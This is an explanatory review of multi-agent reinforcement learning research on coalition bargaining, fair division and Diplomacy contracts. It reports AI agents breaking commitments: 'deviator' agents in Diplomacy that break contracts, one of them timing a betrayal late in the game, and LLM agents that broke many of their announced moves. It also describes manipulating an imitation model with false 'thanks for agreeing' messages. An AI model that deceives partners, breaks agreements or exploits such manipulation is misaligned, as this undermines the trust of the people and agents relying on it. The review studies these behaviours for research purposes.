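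The bots were not strong opponents, however. In the five-party game, only three of the 14 winning teams that include party 9 are pairs, so a bot in that position would usually share the reward with more partners than it needed. It would also refuse half the offers that met its own standard, and each refusal risked ending the game. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully designed bot might beat their agents, and they conclude only that the agents negotiate sensibly.

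### How closely the shares matched the Shapley values

To compare the agents with theory, Bachrach and colleagues trained and evaluated them on 20 boards. Each board had five parties, so there were 100 average shares to compare with Shapley values for each protocol. Most of the shares were close to the Shapley values under both protocols, even though agents in Team Patches make no proposals and have to walk to their partners.

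The agents' shares matched the Shapley values less closely on boards where some parties were much stronger than others. The stronger parties still received more, but the split was more equal than the Shapley values. The overall match improved when the researchers put boards where all parties had equal power back into the sample. This improvement is weak evidence of skill, because every Shapley value on such a board is one fifth, and agents that ignored the weights would also average one fifth.

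The splits may have been more equal because the agents' networks could not work out the Shapley values, which are hard to compute. To test this, Bachrach and colleagues trained a smaller network directly on boards labelled with the correct values. They generated 3,000 boards, trained the network on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. Its predictions were closer to the Shapley values than the agents' shares were. The researchers then trained new agents that could see every party's Shapley value throughout the game, but the splits on unequal boards were still too equal.

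The agents therefore had enough information about who was powerful. Bachrach and colleagues concluded that the learning process was the cause. The agents may have failed to find strong policies for the protocol, or settled on a different outcome because the other agents kept changing.

Alternatively, the agents may have played well and the Shapley value may have been the wrong target, since an equal chance of proposing can give weak parties more than their Shapley shares. Because the agents' shares and the equilibria of ten-round Propose-Accept both correlate with the Shapley values, Bachrach and colleagues inferred that they also correlate with each other. Comparing them directly would have been more useful, as it could have shown whether the more equal splits were mistakes.

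Uncertainty may also make proposers more generous. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) considers three legislators bargaining for up to three rounds. A proposer who reasons perfectly may see that one of the others stands to gain nothing if talks continue, and offer that partner nothing. A proposer who is less sure of her own reasoning, or of her colleagues', may offer the partner more or include everyone in the deal. Agents that learn alongside others face similar uncertainty, although Bachrach and colleagues did not test this explanation.

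### The effect of starting position

The Shapley value does not depend on where the parties are or how soon they can begin to bargain. Bachrach and colleagues tested how much this matters in a version of Team Patches with two patches. The four weaker agents always started near a patch, while the strongest started from zero to ten squares away.

When the strongest agent started beside a patch, it could begin forming a team before the others arrived and demand a large share. When it started further away, its share fell sharply because the weaker agents had time to agree without it. The same thing happened in shorter games. The weights were the same in all these games, so the strongest agent's Shapley value never changed.

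*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a similar advantage in a much simpler setting. Two agents take turns proposing how to split a reward, and each refusal multiplies its value by δ. Let x be the proposer's share. The other agent could refuse and become the proposer, which would be worth δx, so it accepts no less than that. The proposer keeps the rest, so x = 1 − δx, which gives x = 1/(1 + δ). The proposer receives two thirds of the reward if δ is 0.5 and 52.6% if δ is 0.9.

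Training cannot remove this advantage, because it comes from the protocol. Programmers often choose the discount factor to make learning more stable, but in a negotiation it also helps determine who gets what.

### Fairness or bargaining power?

Bachrach and colleagues describe the Shapley value as a fair division and present their comparison as a test of whether independent learners are likely to share their gains fairly. But the agents' rewards did not encourage fairness, and each agent learned to increase its own share.

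We would also expect selfish players to end up near the Shapley values, because the equilibria that correlate with those values assume that every player cares only about its own payoff. The experiment with starting positions supports this reading. An agent that started ten squares away added as much weight to a team as one that started beside a patch, so dividing the reward by contribution would have given both the same share. The distant agent received less because the others could finish without it.

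The results are therefore good evidence that the agents responded to bargaining power. To show fairness, an experiment would need an agent that could take more than its fair share and did not.

### Sharing delivery routes

In a voting game, the weights and the quota determine which teams will succeed, but businesses often have to do a lot of work to find out what a partnership would be worth. In *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing*, Mak, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied delivery companies that could shorten their routes by serving each other's customers. Calculating a coalition's savings means solving a difficult routing problem, and an exact method has to do this for every possible coalition, which Mak and colleagues say is impractical for more than six companies.

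The agents were trained to bargain for three companies, each with one depot and three customers. They could see all 12 locations, but not how much each coalition would save. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a coalition and a percentage of the savings for each member, and the other members accepted or refused. A refusal reduced the value of any later deal by 5%, and the talks could last up to ten rounds.

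In one of their examples, the companies' routes have a total length of 3.35 if they work alone. The possible savings are:

| Coalition | Total saving | Saving per member |
|---|---|---|
| Companies 1, 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| Companies 1 and 2 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Companies 1 and 3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Companies 2 and 3 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The three companies would save the most together, but if members always split the savings equally, companies 1 and 2 each save more by leaving out company 3.

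Mak and colleagues found that standard multi-agent methods did not work on this problem. The researchers first trained a network on a million examples to predict how well a coalition would do, and built the agents on top of it. When an agent accepted an offer, the training method compared the result with an estimate of what the agent would have received by refusing, if the others had acted in the same way. They also began many training games in later rounds, because skilled agents agree almost at once and would otherwise forget what to do after a refusal. Each trained agent could act alone, but the training was centralised, using information about all the agents, unlike the independent learning in DeepMind's experiments.

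The agents' behaviour went through three phases. At first, proposers asked for as much as 90% of the gain, and responders sometimes agreed. The responders then learned to refuse, and after a while agreements came quickly but were still unequal. In the second phase, responders found they could do better by holding out for a chance to make their own proposals, which pushed proposers towards equal shares. By the end, the agents divided the gains almost equally and needed 1.03 rounds on average to agree, compared with about 1.8 for bots that acted at random.

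The trained agents proposed the best coalition for themselves 77% of the time. A bot that always proposed an equal split among all three companies did so 62% of the time, and the random bot 25%. On average, the coalitions the agents proposed were worth 3.9% less than the best ones. When Mak and colleagues removed the 5% penalty for delay, the agents proposed the best coalition 68% of the time, probably because learning became less stable.

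The Shapley values accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the agents' payoffs (R² = 0.76). Mak and colleagues also report a mean squared error of 0.08 and a mean absolute error of 0.01. They probably swapped the two figures, since squaring an error smaller than one makes it smaller, so the mean squared error should be the lower one.

The agents shared savings almost equally within a coalition, rather than according to each member's contribution, and tended to exclude companies that contributed little. Mak and colleagues nevertheless call these outcomes fair. In the example above, the Shapley values are 0.46, 0.34 and 0.08. An equal deal between companies 1 and 2 would give them 0.38 each and company 3 nothing, and 0.12 of the possible saving would be lost. An earlier version of the research, *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), fixed equal shares in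 advance. The later agents learned roughly the same rule through bargaining.

The agents settled 512 cases in three seconds, while calculating the Shapley values took 24.3 seconds. The time saved should grow with more companies or more complicated routes. But Mak and colleagues tested only three companies, all of which shared their delivery information honestly, and left open whether a company would gain by misreporting its costs.

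### Learning what a partner can do

Sometimes a company can judge a partner only by working with it. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2004), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, designed agents for this situation. Each agent assigns probabilities to the possible abilities of the others and updates these probabilities after every joint project. If a house sells for a high price, for example, the plumber who worked on it has reason to think better of the electrician and the carpenter. In their version of the core, the "Bayesian core", coalitions and shares are stable given what the agents currently believe about one another.

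An agent of this kind has to decide whether to stay with a familiar partner or try a new one. In a longer account of the method, *Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty*, Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2010) add the value of what an agent could learn to its expected payoff. Suppose a plumber earns 10 with a familiar electrician. A new electrician would bring in either 4 or 14 with equal probability, for an average of 9. If the plumber cared only about the next job, she would stay with the familiar partner. But there is a one-in-two chance that the new electrician is better by 4, so the information is worth 2. Adding this to the average of 9 gives 11, which is more than 10, so the plumber should try him.

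The researchers tested several methods on simulated software companies of five or ten agents, which bid for projects for 500 rounds. The agents knew each other's roles but not how skilled the others were. With five agents, the method that included the value of information usually did best, and the one based only on the next payoff did worst. A cruder method, in which each agent assumed its partners had their most probable skill levels, also did well and sometimes came first. Agents that used it found a few good partners and stayed with them. By the end they still knew little about most of the others, so good results do not prove that an agent has an accurate picture of its possible partners.

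Even when five agents knew each other's skills from the start, they earned 24% less in total if they could make only one proposal per project than if they could negotiate at length.

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier focused on what agents learn from working together and did not model strategic bargaining. Bachrach and colleagues also objected that the Bayesian calculations required a lot of computation. *Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026), which is about estimating coalition values from noisy payoffs, calls the approach influential.

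### Adding messages, payments and commitments

In Propose-Accept, agents can communicate only by making offers and answering them. In *Deep reinforcement learning with emergent communication for coalitional negotiation games* (2022), Chen, Yang and Su let the proposer attach a message of three symbols from an alphabet of five. The 125 possible messages were cheap talk (they did not directly affect payoffs), had no fixed meaning, and could be false. Their agent, DALSL, also had a memory of earlier rounds.

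Chen and colleagues tested DALSL in three-party voting games. When two DALSL agents played with a rebuilt version of DeepMind's agent that could also send messages, the DALSL agents averaged 31.0 points each and the rebuilt agent averaged 26.8. Some of this advantage may have come from having two agents of the same kind in each game.

The learning agents agreed sooner and earned more when they could send messages, but they also left the third party out more often. Two-party coalitions rose from 65.75% of agreements without messages to 89.5% with them. In games with a hand-written bot that could send only one fixed message, messages made the two DALSL agents more likely to team up with each other and less likely to include the bot.

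Payments can lead agents to cooperate when they would otherwise refuse. In one experiment in *History Matters* (2026), two independent learners took turns deciding whether to help each other. After 5,000 training games, both had learned to refuse. In a version that allowed them to transfer money, both helped at every opportunity.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) lets agents choose whether to commit to a joint plan. Each agent proposes its own action, sees the plan formed by everyone's proposals, and then decides whether to commit. The agents learn separate policies for proposing, committing and acting, and their training accounts for how a proposal changes what the other agents expect and do.

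Other researchers set the division of the payoff themselves instead of leaving it to bargaining. *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the amount that a group could gain by leaving, called its excess. The nucleolus is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. In the parliament of 49, 49 and 2 seats, it gives each party a third. Any two parties could still gain a third by breaking away, but under any other division some pair could gain more. The method adds a limit on the largest excess to the agents' learning. This makes coalitions less likely to break up, but the agents' behavior no longer shows what self-interested parties would agree to.

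### When every agent is learning

Most reinforcement learning methods assume that the average result of an action in a given situation stays the same over time, which is not true when the other parties are learning too. Suppose party 9 learns to hold out for three units, and parties 7 and 8 respond by choosing each other, as in the three-round game. Party 9 then learns to accept two units, the others invite it again, and holding out may work again. The agents can keep repeating this cycle even though each responds sensibly to its own experience.

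Bachrach and colleagues warn that their agents may cycle in this way and never reach an equilibrium. They averaged the results over a hundred or more runs, and such averages can look steady even if the policies in each run are still changing. They suggest alternatives such as fictitious play, in which each agent responds to the others' average past behaviour instead of their latest policies.

Changes in the coalitions themselves cause a similar problem. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) divided twelve agents into three groups by rewarding members of the same group for choosing the same action. After 10,000 games, it swapped two agents between groups, and the agents had to learn to coordinate with new partners.

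Independent learning is still used despite these difficulties. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) applies it to countries that propose climate agreements to each other, accept or refuse them, and then set their policies. Negotiation earns no reward, so each country must learn an agreement's value from its later effects while the other countries are also changing their policies.

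Another limitation is the small number of parties. DeepMind's boards had five, and the experiments with delivery companies and with DALSL had three. The number of possible proposals grows quickly with the number of parties. Five parties can divide seven units among themselves in 330 ways, ten parties in 11,440 and twenty parties in 657,800. Training on small games also provides little evidence about negotiation in ordinary language, where parties can make vague offers, give reasons and refer to events outside the game.

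Accepted deals in Propose-Accept are binding, so agents never have to decide whether to keep their word or trust a partner. Without binding deals, independent learners may not form alliances at all. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) found that they failed to form alliances in competitive games with more than two players, but succeeded once they could make contracts with each other.

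## Making and enforcing agreements between Diplomacy agents

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* also tested contracts that agents could break at the risk of punishment. In Gifting, a three-player game in which agents either give chips to each other or discard them, the agents at first drew every game and received a third of the reward each. Later, two agents would pair up and take half the reward each, leaving the third with nothing. They gave fewer chips than agents with binding contracts, probably because partners sometimes broke their contracts.

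In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) gave no-press agents a way to agree on moves, first through binding contracts and then through contracts that agents could break. The agents communicated only by proposing and choosing contracts, without natural language.

### Contracts over the next turn

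A contract between players i and j restricts their moves for the coming turn only. It is a pair D = (R_i, R_j), where R_i is the set of moves that player i may still make, and R_j is the same for player j. In one example, Red must keep its unit in Ruhr out of Burgundy and move its unit in Piedmont to Marseilles, while Green must move its unit in Brest to Gascony.

The agents used the policy and value networks of Anthony and colleagues, which were trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning. Kramár and colleagues kept these networks fixed and added negotiation. An agent under contract gives every forbidden move a probability of zero and rescales the others to add up to one. If its policy gives three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a contract rules out the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4.

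The agent values a contract by simulating the next turn many times. It draws moves for the two partners from their restricted policies and moves for the other five players from their usual ones. It then averages the value function's estimates of each player's chance of winning. For simplicity, the simulation assumes that the other five make no deals among themselves.

The researchers tested two protocols. Under Mutual Proposal, the only contract two players can make is Peace, which means that neither may move into a province the other occupies, enter or hold a supply centre the other owns, or help anyone else to do so. An agent proposes peace if its simulated chance of winning is higher with the contract than without it, and the contract takes effect if both players propose it. The agent uses the same sampled moves for both estimates and redraws only those that would break the peace, which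 reduces the influence of luck on the comparison. A player can be at peace with several others at once and must then obey the restrictions of every contract.

Under Propose-Choose, a contract fixes the orders of every unit the two agents own. Each agent may propose one contract to each of the others, and then chooses a single contract from those it has made or received. Two agents have a deal only if they choose the same contract. An agent may also indicate that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's. If both do so but prefer different contracts, the program picks one at random. Since no agent can have more than one deal per turn, an agent that asks for too much may lose its partner to a rival.

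### Choosing a contract by the Nash bargaining score

The agent cannot check every pair of moves, so it samples some for itself and a possible partner, and ranks them by a weighted sum of the two players' chances of winning. It keeps the best few for each side and considers every combination. Each combination is a possible contract, which the agent rates by its Nash bargaining score:

score = max(0, d_i − q_i) × max(0, d_j − q_j)

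Here d_i and d_j are the two players' chances of winning with the contract, and q_i and q_j are their chances without it. If the contract would lower either player's chance of winning, the score is zero.

Suppose that Austria and Italy are considering two contracts:

| | Austria's chance of winning | Italy's chance of winning | Gains in percentage points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 14% | 10% | | |
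| Contract A | 22% | 12% | 8 and 2 | 16 |
| Contract B | 19% | 14% | 5 and 4 | 20 |

Contract A adds more in total, but contract B has the higher score because it divides the gains more evenly. Italy is also more likely to accept B. No other contract is better for both players than the one with the highest score. The choice also doesn't depend on the units. If we doubled the scale used to measure Italy's prospects, both scores would double and B's would still be higher.

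A player who refuses a deal may find another partner, so its value without the deal should include that option. Suppose Austria could reach 18% by dealing with Russia. Its gains from the two contracts with Italy shrink to 4 points and 1 point, the scores become 8 and 4, and the agent prefers contract A. Austria gets better terms from Italy because Russia also wants Austria's help, just as firm C improved B's terms in the three-firm example.

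The agents estimate these outside options by simulating the bargaining among all seven players. For each pair, an agent finds the contract with the highest score. It then raises each player's no-deal value part of the way toward what that player could get from somebody else, and repeats the calculation. If it raised the values all the way each time, the simulated players might keep switching partners. When an agent chooses among the contracts on offer, it finds the highest-scoring contract with each partner and picks the one that is best for itself.

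### What the negotiators gained

Kramár and colleagues ran games with one to six negotiators and filled the remaining places with agents that could not communicate. All the agents used the same networks and method of picking moves. Over 10,000 games for each mixture, the negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the silent agents under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. Their advantage grew with the number of negotiators, since each had more possible partners.

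These ratios make each negotiator's gain look larger than it was. If the seven players' win rates add up to 100%, a ratio of 2.49 with six negotiators means that each negotiator won about 15.6% of the time and the silent agent about 6.3%. Seven equal players would average 14.3%, so each negotiator gained little more than one percentage point, while the win rate of the silent agent, which could not join their deals, fell by more than half.

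The two protocols used different contracts, so the gap between them doesn't show that Propose-Choose is a better way to negotiate. Mutual Proposal used Peace contracts, which only rule out attacks, while Propose-Choose used contracts that specify a full set of orders, which let two players plan an attack together. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that other contracts might have produced stronger play under Mutual Proposal.

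### Agents that break their contracts

Up to this point the software had held every agent to its contracts. Earlier competitions between Diplomacy programs used the same rule, and *Agent Madoff* (2019) notes that it greatly affected how programs negotiated. The actual rules of Diplomacy don't bind players to their agreements, so Kramár and colleagues next added agents that could agree to one move and make another. They called these agents deviators, and called the agents that always kept their contracts Baseline Negotiators.

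A Simple Deviator negotiates like a Baseline Negotiator and then picks its move as if it had never agreed to anything. Although it doesn't look for ways to exploit its partner, it won significantly more often than the Baseline Negotiators because it kept all its options while its partners gave up some of theirs.

After each deal, a Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and uses simulations to find its best move overall and its best move within the contract. If the best move overall has even a slightly higher estimated value, the agent makes it and breaks the contract. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as Baseline Negotiators.

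Neither agent plans a breach when it agrees to a contract, so its breaches are broken commitments but not lies, if a lie is a statement the speaker already believes to be false. Kramár and colleagues call agents that keep their contracts "truthful", but the experiments measured only whether the agents' moves matched their agreements.

### Shunning and punishing deviators

The researchers then built two kinds of agent that respond to a breach. Both keep their own contracts and behave like Baseline Negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them.

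If a partner breaks an agreement, a Binary Negotiator makes no deals with it for the rest of the game. This greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage, and in some mixtures of the two agents the Binary Negotiators won more often. When there were few Binary Negotiators, the deviators could still win more often.

A Sanctioning Agent goes further and tries to make the deviator lose. Instead of choosing the move with the highest value for itself, V_i, it chooses the one that maximises

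V_i − αV_j

where V_j is the deviator's chance of winning and α sets how much the agent cares about punishment. Kramár and colleagues used α = 1. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 25%, while another would give them 17% and 18%. The scores are −5 and −1, so the agent makes the second move. It gives up three points of its own to take seven from the deviator. If several partners have broken contracts with it, it subtracts all their chances of winning.

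When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won much less often than the agents they had cheated. In games without deviators, the Sanctioning Agents had nobody to punish, so they kept the benefits of negotiation.

### Deviators that choose their moment

Conditional Deviators are easy to punish because they break contracts for even a small gain, often early in the game. A more patient agent might do better, so Kramár and colleagues designed the Learned Deviator, which keeps all its contracts until two conditions hold.

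The agent breaks a contract only if the gain from doing so, φ, exceeds a threshold. This gain is the value of its best move minus the value of the best move its contracts allow.

The agent must also have little to lose from retaliation. It compares its strongest contract partner's chance of winning with the combined chance of all the remaining players. The smaller of the two, ψ, must fall below another threshold. Suppose that after a breach the deviator would have a 60% chance of winning, its strongest partner 8% and the others 32%. Then ψ is 8%, and the partner can do little to retaliate. With chances of 50%, 45% and 5%, ψ would be 5%. The partner is strong in this case, but it is the deviator's only serious rival and would probably attack anyway, so the deviator has little to lose by provoking it.

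Once both conditions hold, the agent behaves as a Conditional Deviator for the rest of the game. The researchers tried a grid of thresholds, playing more than 40,000 games with each pair of settings, always with one Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents. The best settings gave these results:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
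| Average turn of the first breach | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Deviator's wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent, all games | 1.7% | 1.0% |

An advantage of 1.7% means a win rate of about 14.5% instead of 14.3%. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for 40,000 games is about 3% either way, and picking the best of many settings favours lucky ones. The deviator's true advantage may therefore be smaller, or zero. Its high win rate after a breach doesn't prove that the breach was decisive, since the deviator waited for positions in which the others were weak.

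Sanctions removed nearly all the gain from breaking contracts. But the share of contracts an agent keeps is a poor measure of whether it is a safe partner. An agent that made one contract per turn in a 100-turn game and broke only the last would keep 99% of its contracts, yet still betray someone in every game. Kramár and colleagues point out that human Diplomacy players sometimes keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game.

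### When punishment keeps agents honest

Punishment can deter an agent only if the agent takes it into account. The Conditional Deviator looks only one turn ahead, so Sanctioning Agents made it lose but did not make it break fewer contracts. The Learned Deviator did break fewer contracts, because the researchers had tuned its thresholds over many games against agents that retaliate. An agent that has not faced punishment before may not change its behavior.

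*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of agents based on the language model Grok. When victims could report crimes from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. Crime was lower with the record in four of the five paired runs. But one agent committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents who had reported them. This is an extreme case, since the main offender's prompt had encouraged its behaviour. The researchers had also designed the record system they were testing.

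Victims also need to know that a breach has occurred. DeepMind's agents always knew, because Diplomacy players reveal their orders and a formal contract leaves no doubt about which orders break it. They could therefore punish a single breach for the rest of the game without punishing an honest partner. If promises were made in ordinary language, an agent that misunderstood a vague offer could punish an honest partner for the rest of the game. DeepMind's agents also reacted only when a player broke a contract with them, so a deviator could cheat one player and keep dealing with the others.

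Threats also work only if there is likely to be a later chance to carry them out. In the earlier example of repeated contracts, firm B would never work with A again once A had cheated, which deterred A only if further business was likely enough. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger, and the Binary Negotiator comes close to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on simple games in which each player does better by not cooperating. On a scale where 0% is the result if nobody cooperates and 100% is the result if everybody does, the models averaged 7% in single games and 59% when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. If partners changed every round but could see one another's records, the average was only 23% to 32%. With contracts that enforced payments, the average rose to 80%.

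A game of Diplomacy ends, and the players can usually tell when the end is near, so the theory would predict the Learned Deviator's late breaches. Weak players have the same problem earlier in the game. Sanctions protect them least, even though they most need protection, because a player who is close to elimination can't threaten anybody.

Language models are less predictable near the end of a game. Teo (2026) found in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that Qwen 2.5 models kept contributing to a shared fund even when told they were in the last round. Teo also cites Affonso's larger comparison of 25 models, in which models stopped cooperating in the last round.

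Agents that meet repeatedly may still be dishonest, even well before the last round. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played ten rounds in which they announced their moves and then acted, and they could see all the results. Depending on the model and the game, the agents broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements. In a game where diners split the bill equally and are tempted to order expensive meals, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 broke at least 90% throughout. Some broken announcements left the whole group better off. Llama 4 Maverick agents, for example, usually announced that they would order expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

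Punishing a deviator lowers a Sanctioning Agent's own chance of winning, while every other player benefits from a weaker deviator, so each player would prefer to leave the punishing to somebody else. Kramár and colleagues avoided this problem by building the inclination to punish into their agents. When they examined agents that could also learn to stop punishing or to break contracts themselves, they found that a population of Sanctioning Agents was only close to an equilibrium. The more deviators there are, the more punishing them lowers an agent's chance of winning. Bachrach and Kramár (2022) warn in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that cooperation could gradually erode in this way, and suggest having the same players meet over several games or keeping records of their reputations.

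Voluntary punishment can make honest agents worse off. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested language models in a market of 18 agents and later added programs that always cheated. Under one set of rules, agents could spend one unit to take three from anyone they wished to punish. These rules did worst of the eight sets tested, with a total payoff of 685 for honest agents, compared with 1,209 under communication alone. A neutral mediator that carried out trades for both sides, so that neither could cheat, raised the payoff to 1,556.

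Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the punishing to others. That could explain why sanctions didn't help, but not why the market did so much worse with sanctions than without, even in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived. Perhaps the agents punished too much, since each unit spent on punishment destroys four in total. Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so chance may also have played a part.

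Groups sometimes cooperate with very little punishment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven copies of a language model choose in each round between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without sanctions. Llama 3.3 agents nearly always joined the group with sanctions and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, but they punished only about six times for every hundred rewards. People in an earlier version of the experiment punished more often than they rewarded. Agents based on o1-mini, an early reasoning model, joined the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and mostly contributed little or nothing.

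Kramár and colleagues tested their Diplomacy agents only with other programs. The networks first learned by imitating people, but their later training did not keep them close to human play. A contract that scored well for both agents in a simulation might therefore have made little sense to a human partner.

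## Planning moves that human partners will accept

A program that trains only with other programs may learn to cooperate in ways that people don't recognise. Researchers at Meta worked on this problem in no-press Diplomacy before they built CICERO. Their planning method, piKL, looks for strong moves but penalises those that people rarely make.

### Why self-play can fail with partners

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium policy will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. A player who has to cooperate with a partner has no such guarantee, because an unexpected move can hurt both players.

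Suppose that Austria and Italy, in the earlier example, both want to drive the German army out of Bohemia. Either can attack with the other's support:

| | Italy supports Austria | Italy attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Austria attacks | Austria takes Bohemia | Standoff |
| Austria supports Italy | Nobody attacks | Italy takes Bohemia |

If two plans for a joint attack would each succeed, and both players prefer either plan to a failed attack, then both plans are equilibria. Copies of one program can settle on one plan and succeed every time, but the attack always fails when the program meets a partner who is used to the other plan.

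Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested self-play on this kind of game in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*. Their program, DORA, learned without human games. Each turn, it draws a short list of candidate moves from a policy network, uses a value network to look one turn ahead, and calculates an approximate equilibrium among the candidates. Both networks then train on the results. Since the list may leave out the best move, DORA also tries changing the orders of neighbouring units and keeps any change that helps. In one position from the paper, only two moves would dislodge a key enemy unit, and a random draw has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either.

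DORA first played a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. Top human players could practise against it as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall average was 78%. It could still be beaten because it had only approximated an equilibrium, and a program trained specifically to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

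With seven players, self-play was much less successful. The researchers compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier program that looks ahead from a policy learned from human games. They also trained DORA again from a different random starting point. Seven equally good players would each average a score of 14.3%.

| One player | Six opponents | Average score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
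| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |

A difference in strength would not by itself explain SearchBot's 1.1%, because DORA also failed to do well against six SearchBots. The two runs of DORA are better evidence of incompatible conventions, since they used the same method and each still did badly when surrounded by copies of the other.

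DORA also performed poorly in games with people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports a tournament in which a retrained version had an average score of 13% over 50 games and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five. Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which program had played them, and all three criticised DORA. In one game, it attacked Italy, its only ally, while playing as France. In another, it played as Turkey and repeatedly left itself open to Russia, and the expert thought it had failed to allow for human vindictiveness.

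Self-play agents have similar problems in the cooperative card game Hanabi. According to *The Convention Gap* (2026), they score well with copies of themselves but often fail with partners trained separately. Other-Play, a method designed to avoid this, produced agents that did better with people than ordinary self-play agents did. Human data is therefore not the only remedy, although Bakhtin and colleagues noted in 2022 that methods without it had succeeded only in simplified settings.

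### The limits of imitation

The obvious alternative is imitation learning, in which a network learns to give high probabilities to the moves that people made in recorded games. DipNet learned Diplomacy this way, but it was weak by later standards. One SearchBot averaged a score of 49.4% against six copies of DipNet. When Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet further through self-play, it did better against other self-play programs but worse against programs that imitate people.

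In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found the same weakness in other games. A chess program trained to imitate players rated from 1900 to 1999 played below their level, except in very fast games. Programs that imitated top Go players also played worse than those players.

Strong players may be harder to imitate because they look further ahead, and a network can copy their moves without doing the calculations behind them. The chess results support this. When Jacob and colleagues added look-ahead search to the imitation programs, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900, but by only 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100.

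An imitation agent can also reach positions that its training data hardly covers. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tested such agents in three-player Hanabi, and they scored zero in 70.92% of games. After reinforcement learning that kept them close to human play, they scored zero in 0.27% of games.

In games with messages, imitation can confuse cause and effect. In an example from Brown and colleagues, England could convoy an army to Norway, and their imitation model gave this move a probability of about 94%. Russia, which preferred that the army go to Belgium, then sent England the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave the move to Belgium a probability of 85%. Human players usually send such messages after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a reason to make the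 move. An opponent who discovered this could control the program's armies by thanking it for moves it had never agreed to make.

### How piKL works

Jacob and colleagues designed piKL to combine planning with imitation. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. A policy learned by imitation, called the anchor policy, represents the usual human play. Player i's utility is:

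U_i(π_i, π_−i) = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i)

Here π_i is the player's policy, π_−i stands for everyone else's policies, u_i is the player's expected score, and τ_i is the anchor policy. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy is from the anchor:

D_KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ_a π(a) ln[π(a)/τ(a)]

The penalty is zero when a policy is identical to the anchor policy and rises steeply when the policy often chooses moves that are rare under the anchor. The number λ scales the penalty.

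In each round of planning, piKL calculates Q(a), the average value of move a if the other players follow their currently predicted policies. It then gives each move a probability proportional to:

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Suppose a player has two moves. People choose the first 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first has a value of only 0.3 and the second has a value of 0.5.

| λ | Weight of first move | Weight of second move | Probability of second move |
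|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × e^0.3 = 1.21 | 0.1 × e^0.5 = 0.16 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 × e^3 = 18.1 | 0.1 × e^5 = 14.8 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 0.9 × e^30 | 0.1 × e^50 | Almost 100% |

Each increase of λ in a move's advantage multiplies its odds against the other move by e, or about 2.7. With λ = 0.1, the second move's advantage of 0.2 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7.4, raising them from 1:9 to nearly even.

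For λ = 0.1, the best compromise is to choose the second move 45% of the time. This gives an average value of 0.39, less a penalty of 0.04, which leaves 0.35. Copying the anchor gives 0.32 with no penalty. Always choosing the second move gives 0.5, less a penalty of 0.23, which leaves 0.27.

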